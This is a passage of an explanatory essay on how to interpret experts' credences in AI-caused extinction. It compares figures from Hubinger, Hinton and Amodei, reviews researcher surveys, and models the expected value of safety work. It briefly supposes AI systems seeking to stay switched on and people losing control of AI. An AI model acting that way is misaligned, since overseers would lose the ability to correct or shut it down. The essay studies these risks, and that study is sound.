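# High Credences in AI-Caused Extinction and What They Lead People to Do

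## What it means to give AI a ten percent chance of ending humanity

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing every human within ten years above ten percent. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Many people with similar jobs hold similar views. Perhaps they do the work because they expect a disaster, or perhaps something about the work, or about who takes it up, explains why they expect one. Understanding how the belief and the job are connected first requires knowing what a person is claiming with a number like Hubinger's.

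The number is a credence: a person's degree of belief in a claim, as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim is as confident of it as of drawing the one black ball from a bag that also holds nine white ones. (Philosophers often explain credences through bets instead. A credence of 0.1 means treating ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. This works badly for extinction, since nobody would be around to collect.)

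A credence in AI catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom). The term began among the rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty, and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous scientists began to warn publicly about AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define it as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. In practice, people use the term for quite different things.

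Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The belief he attributes to "we" is only that AI *could* do it, which fits any credence above zero. The number is his alone, and it is a lower bound rather than an estimate, so a person at 11 percent and a person at 70 percent could both have written the sentence. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In a follow-up, which appears in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence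 arising from recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

### What a figure has to fix

Two people's figures are comparable only if they are credences in the same claim. Figures for AI catastrophe tend to differ in the outcome they cover, the time limit, what the speaker assumes about superintelligence, and whether the speaker has adjusted for what other people think.

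The probability a person gives depends on which outcome they mean. Extinction is the death of all humans, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI could leave most people alive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave separate figures for two outcomes in 2023. Both appear in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Christiano gave 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave 46 percent to humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" over the same period. The second figure is more than double the first, although the same person gave both based on the same evidence. Grey and Segerie include only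 the 46 percent in their list of experts' p(doom) figures, next to numbers that other people gave for extinction.

News reports easily make the same mistake. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but his words don't mention extinction. The word "catastrophe" is also ambiguous. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery, which would be horrifying but would not end humanity.

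The time limit can matter as much as the outcome. If the risk of extinction were ten percent in every decade, it would come to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, over thirty years. Conversely, a risk of 10 to 20 percent over thirty years, spread evenly, comes to only about 3.5 to 7 percent per decade. Few people think the risk is spread so evenly, but the arithmetic shows how much two similar-looking numbers can differ. In the exchange of September 2026, Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which left about four years, and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which leaves ten. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote "in the next few years", and widened the outcome to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability. Other people give a probability but no date. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, put his p(doom) at 50 percent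 over an explicitly undefined period.

Then there is the question of what the speaker takes for granted. A conditional credence is a credence in one claim on the assumption that another is true, and it relates to the overall credence like this:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction, given superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(extinction, given no superintelligence)

A researcher might think superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade, and give extinction a 20 percent chance if it does and practically no chance otherwise. Her overall credence is then 0.5 × 0.2, or ten percent. If a journalist asks for her p(doom), she can honestly reply "ten" or "twenty". Christiano's figures from 2023 are conditional, because they assume that someone has built powerful AI. In 2026 he made one conditional claim depend on another. Axios' *AI's extinction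 debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and adding that "if that happens then most people could die".

Estimates of the chance of extinction also depend on how people expect society to respond. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason. Two people may both put the chance at 60 percent, one because she thinks the world cannot prevent the catastrophe and the other because he thinks the world could prevent it but won't bother. They disagree about whether there is any point in trying, so they may act differently.

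Finally, a speaker may be reporting the probability he would give if he had only his own reasoning to go on, or the one he gives after noticing that other well-informed people disagree. Forecasters call the first an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered view. Strictly speaking, only the second is his credence.

### Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei compared

Hubinger's figure is unusually well specified. It is the probability that all humans die within ten years. The estimate is unconditional, so it should already account for any doubt he has about superintelligence arriving in time. "Personally" marks the view as his and not his employer's, but it is unclear whether he adjusted his estimate towards his colleagues' views.

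The estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is harder to interpret. ZME Science reported that when he was asked on BBC Radio 4 about the chance of an AI apocalypse, he answered "10% to 20%". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* describes the claim as human extinction within three decades. Yet in a 2025 interview with CBS, according to TechSpot, Hinton gave the same 10 to 20 percent chance to AI eventually taking control away from humans, which is a different outcome with no date. Both figures could be exact only if he thought the two outcomes were about equally likely. It seems more plausible that he uses "10 to 20 percent" loosely to mean a serious risk, but not the most likely result.

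In a public question-and-answer session in 2024, Hinton put his own estimate of the existential threat above 50 percent. He said he doesn't usually give that number because other people think the risk is lower, and that his 10 to 20 percent range takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the higher figure, and most newspapers quote the lower one.

Fortune (2023) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) two years later, he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Those add up to 100, which leaves no room for a middling future. He was therefore probably dividing all futures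 into good and bad, and the bad ones could include a permanent dictatorship or a ruinous war as well as extinction. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", so a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that Amodei had put extinction at 25 percent.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time limit | Assumes superintelligence? | Adjusted for others' views? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
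| Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% | all humans die | 10 years | no | unclear |
| Hinton, BBC | 10–20% | extinction | 30 years | not stated | probably, going by his 2024 explanation |
| Hinton, CBS, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control | none | not stated | probably, for the same reason |
| Hinton, 2024 | above 50% | "existential threat" | none | not stated | no |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | not stated | not stated |

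Of the three men's best-known numbers, Amodei's is the highest, but Hubinger's refers to the worst outcome and the shortest deadline. If both answered the same question, Hubinger might well give the higher number, though their statements here aren't enough to tell.

### Why ten percent sounds like a measurement

Most percentages people meet in daily life are frequencies. When a surgeon tells a patient that ten percent of these operations lead to complications, the figure comes from counting past operations. Hubinger's ten percent expresses his degree of belief in a single event that has never happened, and no agreed method exists for arriving at such a number. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, once accepted "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" as his range.

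The answers also change with the wording of the question, in ways that a measured frequency could not. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Hubinger's figure alongside a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5 percent to AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. Catastrophe through loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than AI catastrophe overall.

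Inside an AI company, ten percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside the field heard a firmer estimate. Axios compared the warning to one from Boeing's head of safety, who tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

The comparison is right about the stakes, because a person who sincerely has a credence of 0.1 in disaster has as much reason to stay off the plane as a person who has counted one crash in every ten flights. But it misleads about where the number comes from. A passenger would be sensible to defer to Boeing's head of safety, who would have test results and accident records, whereas anyone who hears Hubinger's estimate has to decide how far to trust Hubinger's judgement.

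In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that when journalists and other non-specialists hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title, they assume it is an expert estimate. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but people studying AI extinction have nothing comparable. Gold grants that such probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs, but he wants AI companies' staff to give their warnings without the numbers.

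Describing the risk in words instead of a number would clear up one misunderstanding but create another. When Christiano spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk", readers couldn't tell whether he meant one in fifty or one in two. A number at least lets people find out that they disagree. Whether Hubinger's number is reasonable is a separate question.

Some listeners took the statement more as a confession than as a forecast. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, described Anthropic's staff as announcing that they were building "what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction". Newport also assumed that Hubinger meant a narrow class of agents built on language models, which run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools. Hubinger's follow-up was about superintelligence, so the two men were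 partly arguing over different claims.

### Three ways a credence and a job could be linked

Safety work is paid or unpaid work whose main aim is to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI, whether through technical research, policy or campaigning. Capabilities work mainly aims to make AI systems more able. Hubinger's job is safety work. Coxon's was capabilities work, since he researched pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The line between the two is not always sharp. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will help make later models safe. If they are right, some capabilities work also contributes to safety, which is why the definitions go by main aim.

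If people who do safety work tend to have higher credences in catastrophe than other people do, at least three explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

Believing that AI could end humanity may change what a person works on. For example, a physicist might read the arguments, come to think that AI has a ten percent chance of killing everyone, and leave physics because of it.

Or the field may be self-selected, meaning that people who already believe in the risk are more likely to enter it. This overlaps with the physicist's story, since her move adds one more believer to the field, but self-selection doesn't require anybody to change course. A student who has worried about AI since school may naturally apply for safety research jobs, while an equally able classmate who thinks the idea is silly never considers them. The average credence among safety researchers would then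 be high from the start, and would be poor evidence of what a randomly chosen computer scientist would conclude after studying the question.

Working in AI may also change what people believe about the risk. Someone might take a safety job for the salary or the interesting problems, with no strong view on extinction, and three years later put the chance at 20 percent. She may have learned something, because staff at AI companies see models that the public does not. She may also have absorbed her colleagues' opinions, or come to need the problem to be important enough to justify her career. Capabilities work could lower a person's credence in the same ways.

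Marks wrote of AI developers, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If that is true, the most worried people may have gone into AI early because of their worry, and so have had the longest to rise. Companies that talk about danger may also attract worried applicants for senior posts, or senior staff may see more and grow more afraid. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the same employees believed before they took the job.

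## How often high credences and safety work go together

The impression that AI safety researchers expect disaster mixes two claims, that most people who do safety work put the chance of catastrophe above ten percent and that most people who put it that high do safety work. Either claim can be true without the other, just as most nurses are women but most women are not nurses.

A table with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, and 300 of them do safety work.

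| | Credence above 10% | Credence of 10% or less | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety work | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Other work | 2,910 | 6,790 | 9,700 |
| Total | 3,150 | 6,850 | 10,000 |

Of the 300 safety workers, 240 have a high credence, which is 80 percent. But 3,150 researchers have a high credence altogether, and the 240 make up less than 8 percent of them, because safety work is so rare. Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning a conditional probability around, gives the same result:

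P(safety work, given high credence) = P(high credence, given safety work) × P(safety work) ÷ P(high credence) = 0.8 × 0.03 ÷ 0.315 ≈ 0.076

In this example, 7.6 percent of researchers with a high credence do safety work, compared with 0.9 percent of those with a low one. So the belief and the job can be closely connected even when few believers work on safety.

### How many machine-learning researchers give ten percent or more

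To find out whether most people with high credences do safety work, one has to count those outside the safety field too. The best evidence comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, its researchers and their collaborators emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

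Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The preprint of the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the sample sizes and averages for those three questions.

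| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

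Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a ten percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The median was higher for the question about control than for the broader question, as in the 2022 wave that Nolan reported, but no respondent saw both questions, so the difference doesn't show that anyone answered inconsistently.

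"At least ten percent" includes people who answered exactly ten, and people tend to give round numbers. The share above ten percent, the threshold in Hubinger's statement, must be smaller, but the published figures don't show by how much. One in ten respondents gave the extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 25 percent.

### Comparing the believers with the size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of organisations and their staff, estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. By 2025 the total had reached about 1,100, with 600 in technical research. If technical research grew at a steady rate, it had about 380 full-time equivalents when AI Impacts ran its survey.

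On the general question, about 1,030 of the 2,704 respondents (38 percent) gave at least ten percent. Even if every technical safety researcher in the world had published at one of the six venues, answered the survey and given at least ten percent, they would make up only 37 percent of those 1,030. If they had instead responded at the same 15 percent rate as everybody else, about 57 of them would have taken part, and they would make up less than 6 percent.

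The estimate of the field's size could be too low. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it missed dozens of organisations. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* relays an estimate of "several thousand people" from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, but that figure also counts people at major AI companies and universities. The number of believers is also too low if it includes only those who replied to the survey. If the authors who didn't reply held similar views, about 7,000 of the 18,459 would have given at least ten percent. For most of those 7,000 to be safety workers, nearly one in five authors at the main machine-learning venues would have to work mainly on preventing catastrophe, which is very hard to believe.

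Counting only people with credences of 25 percent or more makes little difference. They would number about 1,850 among the authors contacted, almost five times the estimated number of people in technical safety. These authors should also be more likely than most people to do safety work, because they already have many of the skills that safety research requires. Among worried plumbers or schoolteachers, the share who do it must be far lower.

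All this describes 2023. AlexChalk (2025), a forum user, asked for newer results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace, who leads the project, replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. The latest wave in the journal version of her paper, published in October 2025, is still the 2023 one. If credences have risen since 2023, the number of believers outside the field has probably risen too, but the field has also grown quickly.

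### Objections to the survey

Several researchers think the survey exaggerates how worried their colleagues are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions mentioned extinction without describing how it would happen.

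Dietterich's complaint applies to the general question, which does make that assumption. The three questions about extinction and disempowerment don't make it, yet respondents gave higher figures for them, so the assumption can't explain the high numbers. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because someone with no particular mechanism in mind may type "10" to mean "I can't rule it out". Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

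Other critics worried about who answers the survey. AI Impacts has received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, and people who share that concern may be keener to respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspected that the survey attracts junior researchers and people who want to be heard, and noted that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

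Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although it named some of the researchers and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have found out more. They also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average author. Neither gap seems to have affected the results much. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, and 59 percent of the highly cited authors gave at least 5 percent to extremely bad outcomes, against 58 percent of all participants. Grace also defended the purpose of the survey, telling TIME that listening to "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter"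 would give quite a different picture.

The researchers' best reply is that only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists had evidently not flooded the survey. But the same figure also supports Dietterich, since it means most of the answers came from people who had not thought about the question in depth.

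The survey's response rate matters little to the claim that most believers do safety work. Even if every author who ignored the survey had a credence below ten percent, the believers would still be the 1,030 respondents, and more than 515 of them would have to be safety workers for the claim to be true. Only about 290 respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of such machines, and one would expect nearly anyone whose job is to prevent a catastrophe from them to have done so.

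For a University College London survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use, misinformation and job losses all ranked higher. The team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

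The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a ten percent chance may well name misinformation as her main worry, especially if she can give only one answer. The London survey suggests that people whose main worry is extinction are much rarer than people who give it ten percent when asked. Safety work could be fairly common among those most worried about extinction, even though it is very uncommon among those who give it ten percent. Neither survey settles this, because neither matched people's answers to whether they worked on safety.

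### What safety workers themselves believe

There is less evidence on whether most safety workers have high credences. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20 percent for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30 percent for it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers covered most of the range from 0 to 100 percent.

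In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers. Most of them doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human-level general ability. Their doubt can't be converted into a credence in extinction, since AI at that level might turn out to be harmless without a general solution to alignment.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled the people attending, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half fell between 14 and 50 percent, so at least three quarters of the group were above ten percent. However, the question didn't specify AI as the cause, so the estimates will include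 some risk from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The summit was also invitation-only, and people who think the risk is small have less reason to attend.

Together, these polls make it likely that most safety workers put the chance of *some* existential catastrophe above ten percent. It is much less clear that most put the chance of extinction alone that high. One person at the 2026 summit gave extinction less than ten percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment that might not even be bad. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues cite, 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median chance of 4.75 percent that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Hubinger's figure for extinction within ten years may therefore be high even by the standards of his own field.

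### Why familiarity and concern go together

If safety workers are more worried than other AI researchers, it may be because they know something the others don't. Severin Field looked for such a difference in knowledge in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, after emailing 1,090. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, which Field had distilled from interviews by the researcher Vael Gates.

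The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view is that AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

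These clusters are only tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

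Field also found that many experts didn't know basic ideas from safety research. One of these is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had *heard* of it. In the detailed results, 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so another 16 percent knew a little.) The better people knew the term, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Similarly, 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that humans can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it.

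A correlation of −0.23 is modest. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation). Some of that may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and worried more. There were only about ten of them, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field took part. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may also have been more likely to respond.

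Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. His results would also fit the reverse explanation, that people's views on AI risk affect how much of the literature they read. Someone already afraid of AI has a reason to read about instrumental convergence, while someone who finds the whole idea silly will probably soon stop reading. A third factor could also produce both familiarity and concern. For example, a student whose friends work on safety may pick up both their vocabulary and their fears.

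Grace and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction or disempowerment a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little. More thought might have led people to a better estimate, or worry might have led them to think more. (The same paper contains a much more dramatic contrast, in which 71 percent of the thoughtful group gave more than ten percent to extremely bad outcomes. That can't be right if, as another of its tables indicates, the group's median for those outcomes was 5 percent.)

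An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked for their views again. Their opinions hardly changed, which is some evidence against the idea that a quick explanation would be enough to persuade sceptics. But only 87 people answered the second time, roughly 22 per text, and nobody spent more than a few minutes reading. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it didn't test what a year of study would do.

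The two-by-two table has the same limitation, since it would look identical however the 240 worried safety workers in it came by their credence.

### People who do not fit the pattern

Many researchers seem to think that the danger is real but that others should work on it. In the AI Impacts survey, 54 percent of those who read a description of the alignment problem called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 70 percent of those asked wanted society to give safety research more priority. But respondents did not generally think that working on alignment today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Only 5 percent said that much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, so most of those who gave extinction a probability of ten percent or more must have preferred something less drastic.

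Part of the explanation is that people can see a ten percent chance of disaster and still be very hopeful. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases, and who sees a ten percent chance that it kills everyone, may feel that her work on better models is worthwhile. Coxon did capabilities work at Anthropic until he resigned, although he believed AI could kill all humans.

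People who think AI-caused extinction is unlikely can still have reasons to work on safety. Some are mainly worried about a future in which people survive but lose control. Others may enjoy the research. A safety researcher's credence also reflects what she expects her field to achieve. Similarly, an engineer who inspects bridges might give a bridge a tiny chance of collapsing because she and her colleagues will keep inspecting it, and she would give a higher number if she thought the inspections were about to stop.

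## The argument from a ten percent risk to working on safety

No decision follows from a credence alone. To get from a ten percent chance of extinction to a change of career, a machine-learning researcher needs further premises about what safety work achieves and what else she could do:

1. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is at least ten percent.
2. Extinction would be extremely bad.
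3. Safety work lowers the chance of extinction.
4. One more person doing safety work would lower it further.
5. Nothing else that person could do would be better.

The conclusion is that she should do safety work. The argument compares her options by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, safety work can be the best choice even for someone who will almost certainly make no difference, as long as any difference she did make would be big enough.

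### What one worker might achieve

Suppose that 10,000 people devote their careers to safety and together cut the chance of extinction from ten percent to nine. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a cut of one percentage point saves 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 82 million, lives in expectation, an average of 8,200 per worker. All this work has a one in 100 chance of saving everybody and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

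If a donor gives $40,000 a year for thirty years to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000, she saves 240 people. The average safety worker in the example saves 34 times as many, but only because of some generous assumptions.

The one-point cut is an invented figure. If the 10,000 workers achieved a tenth of a point, the average would fall to 820 lives.

The average is also the wrong number for someone choosing a career, because she needs to know how much one more worker would add. The first people in a field tend to take the most promising problems, so later arrivals tend to add less. If the total reduction in risk grew with the logarithm of the number of workers, one more worker joining 10,000 others would add about 890 lives, or roughly a ninth of the average (the average divided by ln 10,000, or 9.2).

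Her work could also backfire. Suppose this happens with probability q, and that when it does, the work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. Her expected effect is then multiplied by (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. A 25 percent chance of harm halves the expected value of her career, and a 50 percent chance reduces it to zero. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, a 25 percent chance is enough to reduce it to zero.

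| Cut in risk from 10,000 workers | Extra worker's effect, compared with the average | Chance of doing harm | Expected lives saved by an extra worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | the same | 0% | 8,200 |
| 0.1 point | the same | 0% | 820 |
| 1 point | a tenth | 0% | 820 |
| 1 point | a tenth | 25% | 410 |
| 0.1 point | a tenth | 25% | 41 |
| 1 point | a tenth | 60% | −164 |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and fairly ordinary disagreements about them change whether the safety worker ranks far above the donor or well below her.

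### Whether the risk has to be ten percent

In this example, the starting risk matters only because it affects how much risk safety work can remove. A cut from ten percent to nine saves as many expected lives as a cut from fifty to forty-nine. If safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk exists, it saves 8,200 expected lives per worker when the risk is ten percent and 820 when it is one percent. The value then rises in proportion to the risk, with no threshold at ten percent.

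When safety work is compared with an alternative such as donating, there is a threshold of risk below which it does less good. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, the average safety worker matches the donor's 240 lives at a risk of 0.3 percent. If an extra worker achieves a tenth of the average and has a 25 percent chance of doing harm, the risk has to be nearly 6 percent. Two people with the same views about AI can therefore have thresholds that differ by a factor of about twenty because they disagree about safety research.

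Economists who have studied how much society should spend to reduce the risk also find that a one percent risk is more than enough to justify spending on it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use to assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a one percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

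How much of that to spend depends on what the money can achieve. In his main scenario, Jones assumes a one percent risk that arrives once, ten years from now. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67 percent. With an initial risk of 2 percent, the best amount is 23.2 percent of GDP, and with 0.5 percent it is 8.3 percent. With a risk of about 0.1 percent, it is zero. All of these figures count only people already alive.

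Jones also gives an approximate test for whether any spending is worthwhile. He multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, society should spend nothing. In the main scenario the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so the cutoff is a risk of about a third of one percent.

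Under this test, someone who is pessimistic about safety research does need a higher credence in disaster for the research to look worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the product would fall to 0.6 at a one percent risk, which is too low to justify any spending. At a ten percent risk, the product would be 6, which is high enough.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of inputs, including risks between zero and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The results show that paying to prevent a disaster can make sense without near certainty that it will happen, or as Quality Digest quotes Jones, "You don't have to believe the probability is 90%". The inputs for effectiveness are guesses, so the model can't establish that safety spending works.

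Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for AI that makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year. Under their preferred assumptions, the planner would accept a risk of less than 0.28 percent. This result depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. Their preferred assumptions put a ceiling on how good wealth can make life, so no amount of growth compensates for much risk. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45 percent.

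Yet even this bolder planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a ten percent risk. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, consumption would return to its starting level within about seven or eight years. The planner would give up about a quarter of consumption to remove a one percent risk of extinction now and another one percent risk fifty years later. These figures describe what the planner would sacrifice if the risk could be eliminated, and they don't show that anyone knows how to eliminate it.

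A higher estimate of the risk strengthens the case for working on safety, but usually by less than people who argue about p(doom) might expect. Going from ten percent to twenty doubles the value of removing a given fraction of the risk, whereas plausible estimates of what one worker contributes differ by a factor of hundreds. Ten percent does have an advantage over very low figures, because someone who holds it could be wrong by a factor of five and still have good reason to worry. Someone at 0.01 percent can hardly tell whether the right figure is a hundred times smaller.

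### How bad extinction would be

Almost everyone agrees that the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be extremely bad, but people disagree about how much to add for those who would otherwise have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. If humanity could last for millions of years, the 82 million expected lives in the example are a tiny part of what is at stake.

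The case for prevention doesn't need to appeal to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on avoiding catastrophes. They think the appeal to future generations would justify too much, including reducing the risk even when doing so places extreme burdens on people alive today.

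Many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that these two beliefs conflict, even though they seem to support each other.

His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that each century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. If humanity gets through the present century, it gains v for this century, (1 − r)v in expectation for the next, (1 − r)²v for the one after, and so on forever. The series adds up to v/r.

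Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, so the value of the action is

fr × v/r = fv

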